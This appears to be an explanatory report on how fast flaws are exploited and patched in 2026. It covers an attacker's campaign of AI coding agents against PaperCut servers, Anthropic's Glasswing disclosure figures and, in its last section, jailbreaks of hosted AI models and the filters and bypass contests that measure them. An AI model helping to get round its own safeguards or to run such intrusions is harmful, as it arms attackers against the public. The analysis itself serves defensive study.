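PaperCut makes print management software for schools and offices. Attackers were exploiting two flaws in the software before the company had a patch, which makes them zero-days. CyberExperts dates the first attacks, seen by the security firm Huntress, to 26 August 2026. PaperCut published a warning on 27 August, Australian time, and told customers to immediately block access to their servers from the public internet.

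The security team of a university customer that had been attacked supplied data that let PaperCut reproduce a flaw, according to Help Net Security's *PaperCut NG/MF vulnerabilities exploited in zero-day attacks* (2026). PaperCut released the first emergency patch at 2:10 a.m. on 28 August, at most 26 hours after the warning.

PaperCut's *URGENT Security Advisory* (2026) records a second emergency patch later the same day and a third on 1 September. The third blocked further routes that attackers were already using and repaired some logins and card lookups that no longer worked after the earlier patches. A fully tested release arrived only on 10 September. The emergency patches kept the version number of the software they replaced, so the program's own security notice could not distinguish a patched server from an unpatched one. Customers on version 23 or older got no patch for their version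 and had to upgrade first.

On 31 August, CISA added the flaws to its list of vulnerabilities under attack (Beazley Security, 2026). The same day, an attacker who probably spoke Russian began a much larger campaign. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* describes it in detail, using traffic that the security company's sensors picked up worldwide.

The attacker first used AI to build an exploit and test it against a practice network. Hundreds of AI agents then attacked real targets. They ran on Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, but used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The first real break-in came less than four hours after the attacker started with an empty workspace. Once the full campaign started, the agents broke into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

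GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised servers, belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Education accounted for 204 of them, probably because so many schools use PaperCut. The agents took login credentials from 280 victims but gained control of the whole network at only 12. At one American high school, that took seven minutes. Many victims may have avoided worse damage because the attacker never returned to them.

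The agents also broke into systems in countries on the attacker's own list of 28 to avoid. China and Kazakhstan were among them, according to GreyNoise. The attacker's motive is unknown. An analyst at Blackpoint Cyber, which investigated the campaign separately, told The Hacker News (*PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances*, 2026) that the methods fit someone collecting access to networks, perhaps for resale, but that the evidence was inconclusive.

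When this campaign began, the first patch had been out for more than three days and the advice to block outside access for about four. The damaging delay was therefore in deployment, though some victims may have installed an early emergency patch that did not fully protect them, since PaperCut later told everyone on the first two versions to upgrade at once. Blocking outside access at the firewall needed no patch and would have kept these attackers out. GreyNoise saw an ordinary web firewall stop them in at least one case.

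It is hard to judge how much the AI agents added without a comparable campaign run by people. Ransomware groups attacked PaperCut through two other flaws in 2023, before such agents existed. The 2026 campaign stands out because one attacker could build the exploit in an afternoon and use it almost everywhere at once. By 10 September PaperCut reported that most customers had patched or firewalled their servers and that new break-ins had slowed considerably, although attackers were still targeting the rest.

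### PHP: a leak before the patch

An estimated 70 percent of websites, including every WordPress site, use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell. Security researchers had reported the flaws after checking the code with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's coverage that month.

Word of the flaws leaked while developers were still working on the patches, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before they were fixed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*, published in December, reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

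Limiting access works immediately and requires no knowledge of the flaw, but readers lose part of the service. The BBC accepted that small, certain loss to avoid a larger one that might never come. SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but that no mass exploitation had followed. The early warning may have given defenders enough time, or the flaws may have been harder to exploit at scale than people feared.

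Deployment may have been slow for PHP in any case. A website's PHP version usually depends on its hosting company or server administrator, and WordPress's forced updates do not change it. In its July survey, Censys found outdated versions of PHP on more than 70 percent of the WordPress sites it could see. As with WordPress itself, an outdated version does not necessarily contain a particular flaw, but the figure suggests that PHP patches can be slow to reach the sites that need them.

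### How the four compare with the averages

Mandiant measures time to exploit from the day of the patch, which gives −64 days for the cPanel flaw, about −1 for PaperCut and about zero for WordPress. The mean of these three is −22 days and the median is −1. Without cPanel, the mean is about −0.5 days. A single flaw that attackers used for months before the patch can therefore lower the average far below zero, even if most attacks start close to the day of the patch.

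The same caution applies to Mandiant's average, which fell from 63 days to −7. AI agents cannot explain most of that fall, because the average had already fallen below zero in 2024, before attackers were using AI agents widely and almost two years before the PaperCut campaign.

Faster reading of patches also cannot explain a negative average. An attacker who works out a flaw from its patch still attacks after the patch is released, so working faster can bring the average down to zero but not below it. A negative average requires attackers who know of flaws before the vendor has fixed them, as with cPanel. AI could also add to those cases if criminals run the kind of search that Kues ran and keep the results to themselves. Mandiant's average covers only flaws known to have been exploited, so it does not describe the typical flaw, which nobody attacks.

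Defenders' patching times have changed much less. In October 2026 the credit-rating company Moody's reported that the median time to patch was 87 days for flaws that attackers were exploiting and 107 days for others. Its data date from February 2026, before any of the four patches came out. If they are representative, organisations patch exploited flaws only 20 days sooner than others. An organisation that took 87 days to patch cPanel or PaperCut would have been exposed throughout the worst of the attacks, which came within four days of each patch. CISA gave federal agencies three days from its listing of the cPanel flaw to fix it, but that deadline fell 69 days after the first known attack.

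Adding Mandiant's 7 days before the patch to Moody's 87 days after it, to say that systems are now exposed for 94 days, mixes two kinds of average. Mandiant's figure is a mean across exploited flaws, whereas the Moody's figure is a median, the point by which half of the repairs are complete. The mean time to patch is usually well above the median because a few repairs take extremely long.

Some studies instead report a half-life, the time until half of all vulnerable systems have the patch. In Lohn and Jackson's model of patching, the half-life is about 100 days and the mean is 144. The model assumes a constant daily patching rate, and under that assumption Moody's median of 87 days implies a mean of about 126. That is 18 days shorter than the model's mean. Comparing Moody's median with the model's mean would overstate the difference as 57 days.

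Systems that never get the patch widen the differences further. Suppose that 5 percent of owners in the model never install it.

| Measure | Everyone patches eventually | 5 percent never patch |
|---|---|---|
| Median of completed repairs | 100 days | 100 days |
| Half-life of all systems | 100 days | 108 days |
| Mean for all systems | 144 days | no limit |

A median of completed repair times leaves out neglected systems, which attackers can keep exploiting for years. The half-life reflects them only slightly. Only the mean shows how much exposure they add, and nobody can calculate it until every system is patched or retired.

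The published figures also differ in what they measure. One study may track individual machines while another counts a company as unpatched until its last machine is fixed, which can lengthen the measured lag from a week to a year. Timing may start when the patch comes out, when CISA lists the flaw, or when a company's scanner first finds it. A company that scans once a month can appear several weeks faster by the last measure than by the first.

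### Embargoes under pressure

An embargo is the period when the people who know of a flaw keep it secret while the vendor prepares a patch. It gives defenders a head start, as long as no attacker finds the flaw or hears about it in the meantime.

The WordPress embargo held long enough for hosts and network companies to set up blocking rules, and the firms that recorded the attacks saw none before the patch. But WordPress develops its code in public, so anyone watching could see the fix about 90 minutes before site owners could install it. The first attacks that Patchstack recorded came three hours after the fix appeared in the code.

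Withholding the details of a flaw after its patch is released now gains very little time. Searchlight Cyber withheld its full account so that defenders could patch over the weekend. Within hours of the patch, exploit code was appearing in public, and two other research teams, Calif and Hacktron, independently worked out the complete attack.

The cPanel warning disclosed even less, only that the flaw let outsiders bypass the login. That was enough for MacDonald's team to start rolling out broad blocking rules within three hours, before the patch existed. That evening the team identified the exact flaw by comparing the patched program with the old one, which a capable attacker could also have done.

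The PHP leak raises a harder problem because it came before there was a patch to study. Kues expects that, as models take over the technical work, researchers will mostly decide which products and parts of a program to examine, and for how long. An attacker who hears a rumour that PHP has a critical flaw no longer has to choose among thousands of programs, and knows that a long search is likely to succeed. At the price of the WordPress search, forty attempts would cost $1,000.

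That price comes from one successful search, and nobody knows how many failed searches it would take to find a typical flaw. No attacker is publicly known to have found the PHP flaws from the rumour alone. Those who broke into the decoy servers may have studied the patch instead. The danger is plausible enough that the BBC and Wikimedia acted on it, but there is little evidence for it so far.

In the WordPress case, Patchstack privately told other security companies about a gap in their firewall rules and waited for them to fix it before publishing. Attackers were already using the gap the day before Jong's article came out. They may have found it independently, since people blocked by a firewall tend to look for ways around it.

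Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 1 percent chance each day of finding a flaw that is under embargo. The chance of discovery is then 13 percent over a two-week embargo and 60 percent over 90 days. If AI raises the daily chance to 5 percent, those figures rise to 51 and 99 percent. A long embargo, once a reasonable gamble, would then almost always fail.

Telling more people in advance has a similar drawback. Each additional host or network company extends the protection available on the first day, but it could leak the information. The choice of whom to tell also matters. Searchlight Cyber's paying customers had two days' notice of the WordPress flaw, and the company uses this as a selling point.

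If attackers already have the flaw, an embargo protects nobody and keeps the victims from learning of the danger. According to webhosting.today's source, cPanel's maker had a private report for the last two weeks of April before it warned anyone. MacDonald's log has records of attackers trying the flaw throughout that time, while server owners who could have blocked access at the firewall did not know they should. Vendors seldom know whether attackers already have a flaw, but the more likely it is, the sooner they should warn people, even without a finished patch, as PaperCut did. Because PaperCut moved so quickly, its customers then faced three emergency patches in five days and, in some cases, logins that stopped working.

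## Project Glasswing and whether attacks followed discoveries

Three months before Adam Kues searched one program for flaws, Anthropic had started a similar search across much of the world's most widely used software. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find serious flaws and write working exploits for them with almost no human help. Anthropic expected other developers to have equally capable models soon. On 7 April 2026, it announced that it would withhold the model from general release and first give access to selected software makers, so they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

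Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives three examples of what the model found. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine. The people who maintain the software had already fixed all of these flaws.

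Anthropic's launch partners were the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it extended the project to about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak.

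In October Anthropic opened its strongest models to more security professionals, in three tiers with different safeguards. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that in a test of 50 tasks with Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked 46 for users cleared only for defensive work and none for users cleared to test systems by attacking them. Existing Glasswing members moved to a tier with even fewer safeguards.

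### From a finding to a patch

Glasswing partners search their own code for flaws and can fix what they find. Anthropic also scans open-source software, where it depends on maintainers, many of them volunteers, to fix the flaws. Anthropic's step-by-step counts cover only this open-source work.

The model produces a candidate, meaning any distinct crash or suspected flaw. A reviewer, usually from an outside security firm, then tries to reproduce the problem and rates its severity again. If the flaw is real and has no fix yet, the maintainers receive a private report and a deadline, and Anthropic publishes the details after the deadline. Until then, Anthropic posts only a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets Anthropic prove later what it knew. The flaw may also get a CVE number or an advisory on the code-hosting site GitHub.

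*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November. The November count of candidates comes from the security company VulnCheck, which tracks Anthropic's public ledger of findings.

| Open-source scanning | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
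| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one tripled. Between the two dates, the number of reported flaws grew by about 149 a week and the number of known patches by about 23. Anthropic misses some patches because maintainers don't always announce them, so the true gap is somewhat smaller.

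The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had rated 6,202 candidate flaws as high or critical in severity. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587, but rated only 1,094 high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 flaws of that severity to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws, so its own reviewing and reporting were also a bottleneck.

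Anthropic also wrote that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average excludes the six in seven reported flaws that still had no patch.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. It compares the 37,966 candidates with the 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger and calls the result "a staggering failure". But maintainers had never heard of most of those candidates, so the comparison reflects Anthropic's backlog more than it reflects patching. The ledger also doesn't match Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 patched flaws. From early September to November, the ledger added 15 fixes, while the dashboard's total rose by 208. The reason for the mismatch is unclear.

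VulnCheck also cites a jump in duplicates, from 2 to 1,670 in two months, as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a ledger duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) provides better evidence of rediscovery, counting 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

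Anthropic says that 94.2 percent of the findings its outside firms reviewed were real. This figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decided not to fix, so it overstates how many findings were new and worth repairing. Claude's severity ratings are also too high. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, looked at 25 of 34 published reports and accepted only six as security flaws, all of low severity.

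The partners' results are harder to check. By October, Anthropic had reported that they found at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July. It expected the true figure to be at least five times higher because only some partners had answered its survey. The total doesn't show how many flaws the partners repaired. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, had already objected to the May figures because almost none of the flaws had patches and Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its claims. He also disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

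### More work for maintainers and users

Anthropic wrote in May that software security was now limited by the work of checking, reporting and patching flaws, rather than finding them. Several maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they were already sorting through large numbers of poor AI-generated bug reports. Others asked for findings straight away, without outside review, and 1,129 of the first 1,596 reports went out this way. Skipping the review shortens Anthropic's queue but leaves the checking to the maintainers.

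Companies have moved faster when repairing their own code, which doesn't require persuading a volunteer in another organisation to act. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning tool used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

The people who run the software must then apply each published patch. The research group Epoch AI counts the high- and critical-severity flaws (CVEs) published each month by 21 large software organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Linux. The monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos was about 490. The count reached about 1,550 in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July. Epoch AI attributes part of the rise to AI making flaws easier to find, but notes that more people may also have started looking.

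Customers see the same increase in their updates. Anthropic reported in May that the latest Palo Alto Networks release had over five times as many patches as usual. Microsoft told customers that its patch counts would keep growing for some time.

About 48,000 CVEs were published across all software in 2025. CISA had counted more than 67,000 for 2026 by September, and Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported a forecast of 96,000 for the whole year. VulnCheck had counted 93,450 by 9 November.

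VulnCheck could attribute only 442 of these to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent. The effect could be larger, because partners often publish flaws under their own names. The 129,000 flaws partners reported outnumber all of the year's CVEs, so most of them cannot have a public entry yet. Some will never get one, since cloud companies often repair their own services without requesting a CVE.

Anthropic is cutting the time maintainers have before it publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) attributes the change to AI making it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. The change applies to reports from 1 January 2027, according to IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快*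 (2026). Anthropic will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch instead of 45, which leaves users less time to install it.

A short deadline helps if it makes maintainers act sooner, but if they are already working as fast as they can, it exposes their users to flaws that have no patch. Anthropic plans to negotiate longer periods for flaws in critical infrastructure and to give maintainers 30 extra days for serious flaws that are already overdue. It has not always enforced its deadlines. In July, VulnCheck counted more than 150 findings that were past the old deadline and still unpublished.

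### VulnCheck's test

If faster discovery mainly helps attackers, the number of exploited flaws should rise with the number of published ones. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, tested this with VulnCheck's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. New CVEs rose 45 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, but newly exploited flaws rose only 10 percent, to 495.

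Early attacks did not increase either. Attackers exploited about 200 of the half-year's new flaws within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. The earlier figures presumably also cover half-years, since Garrity groups flaws that way. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, attackers were known to have exploited 14, or 1.3 percent. Garrity compares this with an overall rate of 1.4 percent and concludes that AI-found flaws are no more likely to be exploited than others.

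But these two percentages measure different things. The 1.4 percent is the number of flaws added to the exploited list in six months, including some published years earlier, divided by the number of new CVEs. The 1.3 percent comes from tracking one particular group of flaws. A closer comparison is the share of all new CVEs that attackers exploited within 31 days. Garrity's figures imply about 35,000 new CVEs, so that share is roughly 0.6 percent.

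On this comparison, attackers used AI-found flaws about twice as often as others. That ratio is uncertain because many of the AI-found flaws had been public for longer than 31 days. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could be between about 0.8 and 2.2 percent, allowing for chance alone.

Another of Garrity's results suggests that attackers are getting faster. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9 to 23.4 percent, and the number exploited in the first month stayed level, so the speed-up seems to have come mostly after the first month, when many organisations still haven't installed the patch.

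Part of that fall may come from the surge in new CVEs. If attackers picked known flaws at random, a surge in new flaws would make the typical flaw they picked younger, and the median would fall even if nobody worked any faster. Better monitoring would also shorten the measured time.

Timing is the main weakness of the test. Half of the evidence of exploitation takes more than 80 days to arrive. Garrity's data end in June, the first month of the surge that Epoch AI recorded, and so exclude the even larger July total. Flaws published in late June had been public for only about a month when the report came out on 28 July. Most of the flaws in the test also predate any effect of Glasswing, which began in April and gave maintainers 90 days before publication. Garrity acknowledges that it is too early to know whether exploitation will catch up, but still considers the danger overhyped on the evidence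 so far.

### Google's count for the following two months

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) extends the evidence to the end of August. Its main figures also appear in Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) and Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026).

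| Google's figures | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 127 | 141 |
| Exploited flaws per month | about 10.5 | about 18 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates high-risk | 28 | 75 |

The monthly number of exploited flaws rose by about two thirds, far more than in VulnCheck's data. High-risk flaws rose most, from 2.3 a month to 9.4. Over the same eight months, monthly CVEs doubled from 5,045 to 10,740.

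Exploitation is still rare. Google saw attackers use 0.23 percent of the flaws published in 2026. The 127 exploited flaws of 2025 were about 0.26 percent of that year's CVEs, so by this count exploitation has grown almost as fast as publication.

The different periods explain some of the disagreement between Google and VulnCheck, since Google's data include July and August. The two organisations also count different attacks. VulnCheck combines reports from many sources, and its list is much longer than Google's. A third of the exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list are in website software, mostly WordPress plugins.

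Google attributes most of the growth to attacks on flaws that vendors have already disclosed. Subtracting zero-days from the monthly totals leaves about 2.5 such flaws a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026. Google's researchers think it "possible" that attackers are using AI to study patches and announcements, but the counts don't show which attackers used AI. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes direct evidence that attackers used AI in at least one case, a zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI.

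In one case, attackers quickly exploited a flaw that defenders had found with AI. An AI agent from the security company Hacktron discovered a way to run commands on BeyondTrust's remote-access products without logging in. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven. They stole data and installed programs that mined cryptocurrency on the victims' computers.

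That flaw was unusually valuable, but AI-found flaws tend to be more useful to attackers in general. Google found that half of them allow an attacker to run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26 percent of other flaws. Google attributes the difference mostly to researchers pointing their AI tools at important software. As of November, only two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic were known to have been exploited. Maintainers and users may have patched the others in time, attackers may have had no use for them, or evidence of exploitation may not have appeared yet.

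### Why slow patching could make 2026 and 2027 dangerous

In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin argues that AI discovery will favour defenders in the long run, but only after a difficult transition in 2026 and 2027. Before AI, skilled people were scarce, so attackers and defenders each searched a small part of the world's code. They rarely found the same flaws, and attackers kept most of their discoveries to themselves. AI makes it possible to search nearly everything, so if defenders find all the flaws first, attackers will have none left to use.

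A general increase in searching isn't enough to support the argument, because it can leave attackers with more flaws that defenders don't know about. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find 2 percent of them independently. Attackers then have about 20 flaws that defenders have missed. If each side instead finds 75 percent, attackers have 750 flaws, and defenders have missed a quarter of those, or about 188.

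Defenders gain if they find almost everything, or if both sides find the same flaws. Chauvin expects a lot of overlap when both sides use the same AI model on the same code. Early access also helps, provided defenders finish their repairs before attackers get a similar model.

Chauvin's best guess is that Mythos and earlier methods have found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code they examined. If so, no later model will find as many old flaws in that code. Chauvin also considers it reasonable to believe that each new model will keep finding subtler ones. In the longer term, developers can search new code for flaws before releasing it, and users won't need to install patches for any flaws removed at that stage.

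For now, most of the flaws that AI finds are in software people already use, so each published patch increases the danger to anyone who hasn't installed it. Older industrial equipment and internet-connected devices may have no way to receive updates. Some owners who can install patches hesitate, with good reason, since a faulty CrowdStrike update disabled computers around the world in 2024.

AI also makes exploits easier to write. In 2025 there were about 4,000 critical CVEs, but CISA added only around 240 flaws to its list of those under attack. Chauvin thinks attackers mostly lacked the time to exploit the rest, and predicts that AI will remove this limit. Chauvin also cites Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, which studies how language models affect the writing of exploits for publicly known flaws.

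The ratio is a rough guide, since CISA's list also includes older and less severe flaws, and many critical flaws may be of little use to criminals. VulnCheck's data did not show the predicted change by June 2026, when exploited flaws were still falling as a share of new CVEs. The fourfold rise in high-risk exploitation in Google's data is closer to what Chauvin expects. Most of those attacks also exploit the delay between a patch's publication and its installation, which is the delay Glasswing does least to shorten.

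## Jailbreaks and the time taken to repair AI safeguards

A hosted AI model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, runs on computers that its developer controls, so a single change takes effect for every user at their next request. Software patches, by contrast, take months to reach everyone because the owner of each device has to install them. The lag in repairing a hosted model therefore depends on how soon the developer learns of a weakness and how long it needs to make a repair that works.

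The weakness in a model's safeguards is usually a jailbreak, an input that makes the model give help its developer meant it to refuse. Many jailbreaks work on only one kind of request. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a field, such as biological weapons, so a person who has one can use the model almost as if it had no safeguards.

### From a report to a repair

A developer may hear of a jailbreak from a customer, a paid tester or a government, or notice it while monitoring conversations. Its staff then try to reproduce the attack and judge what it lets a user do. They change the safeguards and rerun the attack to see whether it still works. OpenAI describes this sequence in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6.

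A developer can fix a jailbreak by changing a filter or the model itself. A filter, which researchers call a classifier, is usually a smaller AI model that reads requests and answers and blocks those that look harmful. The developer can train a new version on examples of the jailbreak, check how many harmless requests it blocks, and switch it on without changing the main model. That can take hours or days. Retraining the main model takes longer because the developer has to check that the change has not damaged the model's other abilities, such as writing code and answering medical questions. These are rough expectations, since developers publish almost no repair times.

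Either repair may block one wording without fixing the underlying weakness. Models and filters learn what to refuse from examples, and people can phrase the same request in endless ways, so a filter trained on one attack may miss the next. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 came out, some of them within hours. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI blocked the specific attacks it knew about, but the Institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. Blocking jailbreaks one at a time can also be slow because a model may have many of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models,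 using only combinations of simple public methods.

### Rapid Response

By 2024, attackers had publicly broken several new defences within hours of their release. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that developers learn quickly from the attacks they see instead of relying on a filter to resist every attack.

Peng and colleagues tested the idea on six known types of jailbreak and three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each model had a separate filter for incoming requests. The defender saw one or a few successful examples of each type. Another language model then wrote 1,000 variations on each type, and the defender used these, along with harmless requests, to update the filter. The researchers then measured how many new attacks got through, using the same six types and altered versions the defender had never seen.

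Further training of the filter worked best of the five updating methods compared. After one example of each attack type, it cut the success rate of the familiar attacks by 99.6 percent and of the altered versions by 93.6 percent, while refusals of harmless requests hardly rose. Much of the improvement came from the machine-written variations. Without them, 12 percent of attacks still succeeded across both groups, compared with about 1.3 percent when the defender used the full set.

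Another method, which blocked requests that matched certain text patterns, also worked well against the familiar attacks but lost much more of its effectiveness against altered ones. It blocked particular wording more than it fixed the underlying weakness.

Even with an average success rate of 1.3 percent per attempt, a persistent attacker can still succeed. If each attempt independently had a 1.3 percent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 73 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer can suspend an account that keeps trying, but the average rate per attempt is still not the chance that a particular attacker will eventually succeed.

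The experiment also made things easier for the defender in two ways. The altered attacks were fixed in advance, so nobody studied the updated filter to design an attack against it, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge could happen. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, and they did not measure how long this detection stage takes.

Peng and colleagues add that quick repair is suited to harms that require many exchanges, because the developer can interrupt them. It may be inadequate where one answer can do great damage, because a filter added later can't take back the instructions from someone who lacked them and has now received them.

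Two years later, companies and researchers still disagree about how quickly jailbreaks can be fixed. Google has argued that fixing them requires long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Peng's results support this for attacks that resemble known ones, but new universal jailbreaks keep appearing, which supports Google's view that the underlying weakness will take long-term work to fix.

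### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with *Rapid Response*, describes a stronger filtering system developed at Anthropic. It starts from a "constitution", a list of rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules allow explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not scaling up the production of restricted chemicals. A language model writes example requests and answers from these rules, and Anthropic uses them to train one filter for requests and another for answers. The answer filter scores the text as the protected model produces it and can stop it partway. When a new hazard appears, staff can add a rule and generate new training examples, which should shorten the development stage.

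Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype protected by a filter and offered up to $15,000. Their task was to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but only because an installation error let some text through after the filter had been triggered.

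The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so Anthropic built a milder version. This version raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and running costs by 23.7 percent. In automated tests, it refused more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the model without filters. The 3,000 hours refers to the prototype and the 0.38 points to the milder version, although people often quote the two figures together.

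Later testers had more success. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran similar contests against four designs, using eight questions. They counted a bypass as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost (separate filters = 100) |
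|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter, then a better one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a better filter if needed | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The 2025 design filters requests and answers separately. Four of the 13 bypasses got all eight questions answered, and the people who found those four needed an average of 27 hours each. Reading the request and the answer together helps because some answers look harmless on their own. This takes more computation, so Cunningham and colleagues added a lighter check that passes only suspicious exchanges to the filter that reads both. In the final design, the lighter check is a probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation,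 and it sent about 5.5 percent of traffic on to the filter.

In about 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one high-risk bypass of the final design and no universal jailbreak. The design refused 0.05 percent of requests, or 500 per million, compared with the 3,800 extra refusals per million that the 2025 paper reported. Most of that improvement came before the new designs, as the separate filters had already lowered the rate to 0.073 percent.

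The 3.5 in the last column is a percentage of the older filters' cost. If those filters added about as much to the model's running costs as the 23.7 percent measured in 2025, the new design adds less than 1 percent. The lower cost may matter more for the lag than the gain in strength does, because a developer is more likely to run a filter on all its traffic if it costs almost nothing.

The evidence that the final design is also the hardest to break is weak. At the rate for the separate filters, 198,000 attempts would produce about four high-risk bypasses on average, but would produce one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The data therefore do not show a clear difference between the final design and the two middle ones. A contest without a winner is also weak evidence that no universal jailbreak exists. No contestant found one for the design with the lightweight filter, but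 experts outside the contest did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Getting past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Two jailbreaks that worked on older filters lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of hard science questions from 74 percent to 32 percent and 49 percent. Cunningham and colleagues found little reassurance in this, because the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce the quality of answers less.

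### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two leading models released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak in the earlier model and more than 7 hours in the later one, about 40 times as long. The Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

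Jailbreaking the earlier model took only 10 minutes partly because the developer had not yet repaired a publicly known weakness, which the expert only had to find and exploit. The later model required a new jailbreak. The Institute attributes such progress to extra layers of safeguards, including Constitutional Classifiers, and to faster repair of universal jailbreaks. It expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts.

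The newest figures, from 2026, concern cyberattacks. On 9 June, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Institute's Xander Davies wrote that his team had needed a few hours to get harmful answers to single questions. Within two more days, the team sometimes got the model to carry out several harmful steps in a row. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the team had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak but did not yet have one. Some universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 took only hours.

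Requests for help with cyberattacks are harder to filter than those about biological weapons, so these times do not show that safeguards have weakened since the 7-hour result. People hired to test a company's security ask for much the same help as criminals. Anthropic writes that the difference is who is doing the work and with what authorisation, which a filter usually cannot detect. For Fable 5, Anthropic decided to block high-risk cyber requests until it has better ways to give access only to people it can trust.

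More capable models do not automatically have better safeguards. In data from a public contest, the Institute found that a model's general ability explained less than 10 percent of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The developer's effort on defences seemed to matter most.

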